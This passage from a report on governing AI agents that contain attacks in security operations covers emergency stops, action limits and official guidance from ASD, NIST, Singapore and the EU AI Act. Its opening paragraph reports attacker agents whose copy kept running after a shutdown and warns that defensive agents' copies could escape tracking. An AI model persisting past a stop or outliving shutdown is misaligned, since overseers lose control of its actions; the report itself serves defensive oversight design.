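In an emergency, a person should be able to block all new actions by the agent at once, without going through the model. Whether to lift existing isolations should be a separate decision, because ending them all could release a real intruder. The stop also has to reach every running copy of the agent. Constellation Research notes that even a kill switch depends on being able to see what agents are doing. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the intrusion, but it found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. Those agents were the attackers, but a company could just as easily lose track of copies of its own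 defensive agent.

There is little evidence for these controls. Canale tested fixed rules outside the model, but those rules limited which alerts the model could close, and the tests were simulated. Shah tested instructions rather than permissions. Hourly limits, protected lists, expiry and emergency stops are established practice in other automated systems. For AI agents that contain attacks in a SOC, they appear to be only recommendations, with no published trial of how well they work against an attacker who knows about them. A SOC can test some of them itself, for example by sending the program forbidden requests and timing how long the emergency stop takes.

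### Official guidance and the law

The Australian Signals Directorate's 2025 guidance on SIEM and SOAR platforms, published jointly with the American cybersecurity agency CISA and others, treats automated response as a help to human responders, not a replacement for them. It advises organisations to get accurate alerts from their SIEM before they automate responses. The guidance is about scripted playbooks, but that order makes as much sense for an AI agent, because an agent also acts on the SIEM's output.

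The American standards body NIST accepts automatic containment in principle. The examples that accompany its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in 2024, include both security software that contains an incident automatically and responders who choose the action manually. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies the framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide which actions need approval.

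Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is closer to grading actions by their consequences. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and do, and to require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It is also voluntary, and because it applies to agents in general, a SOC would still have to decide whether disabling an administrator's account counts as high-stakes.

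The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules probably do not cover most containment agents. The Act places duties such as human oversight on high-risk systems, including safety components used in managing critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. Under Recital 55, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. A power company's agent that only isolates infected computers would therefore normally not be high-risk, even though a mistaken isolation could interrupt the company's operations.

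The word "solely" matters because an agent that also regulated water pressure would be much harder to exempt. The recital guides interpretation of the Act but is not binding, and it concerns only this one category. If an employer also used the agent's records to evaluate staff behavior at work, the system could count as high-risk under the Act's separate employment provisions.
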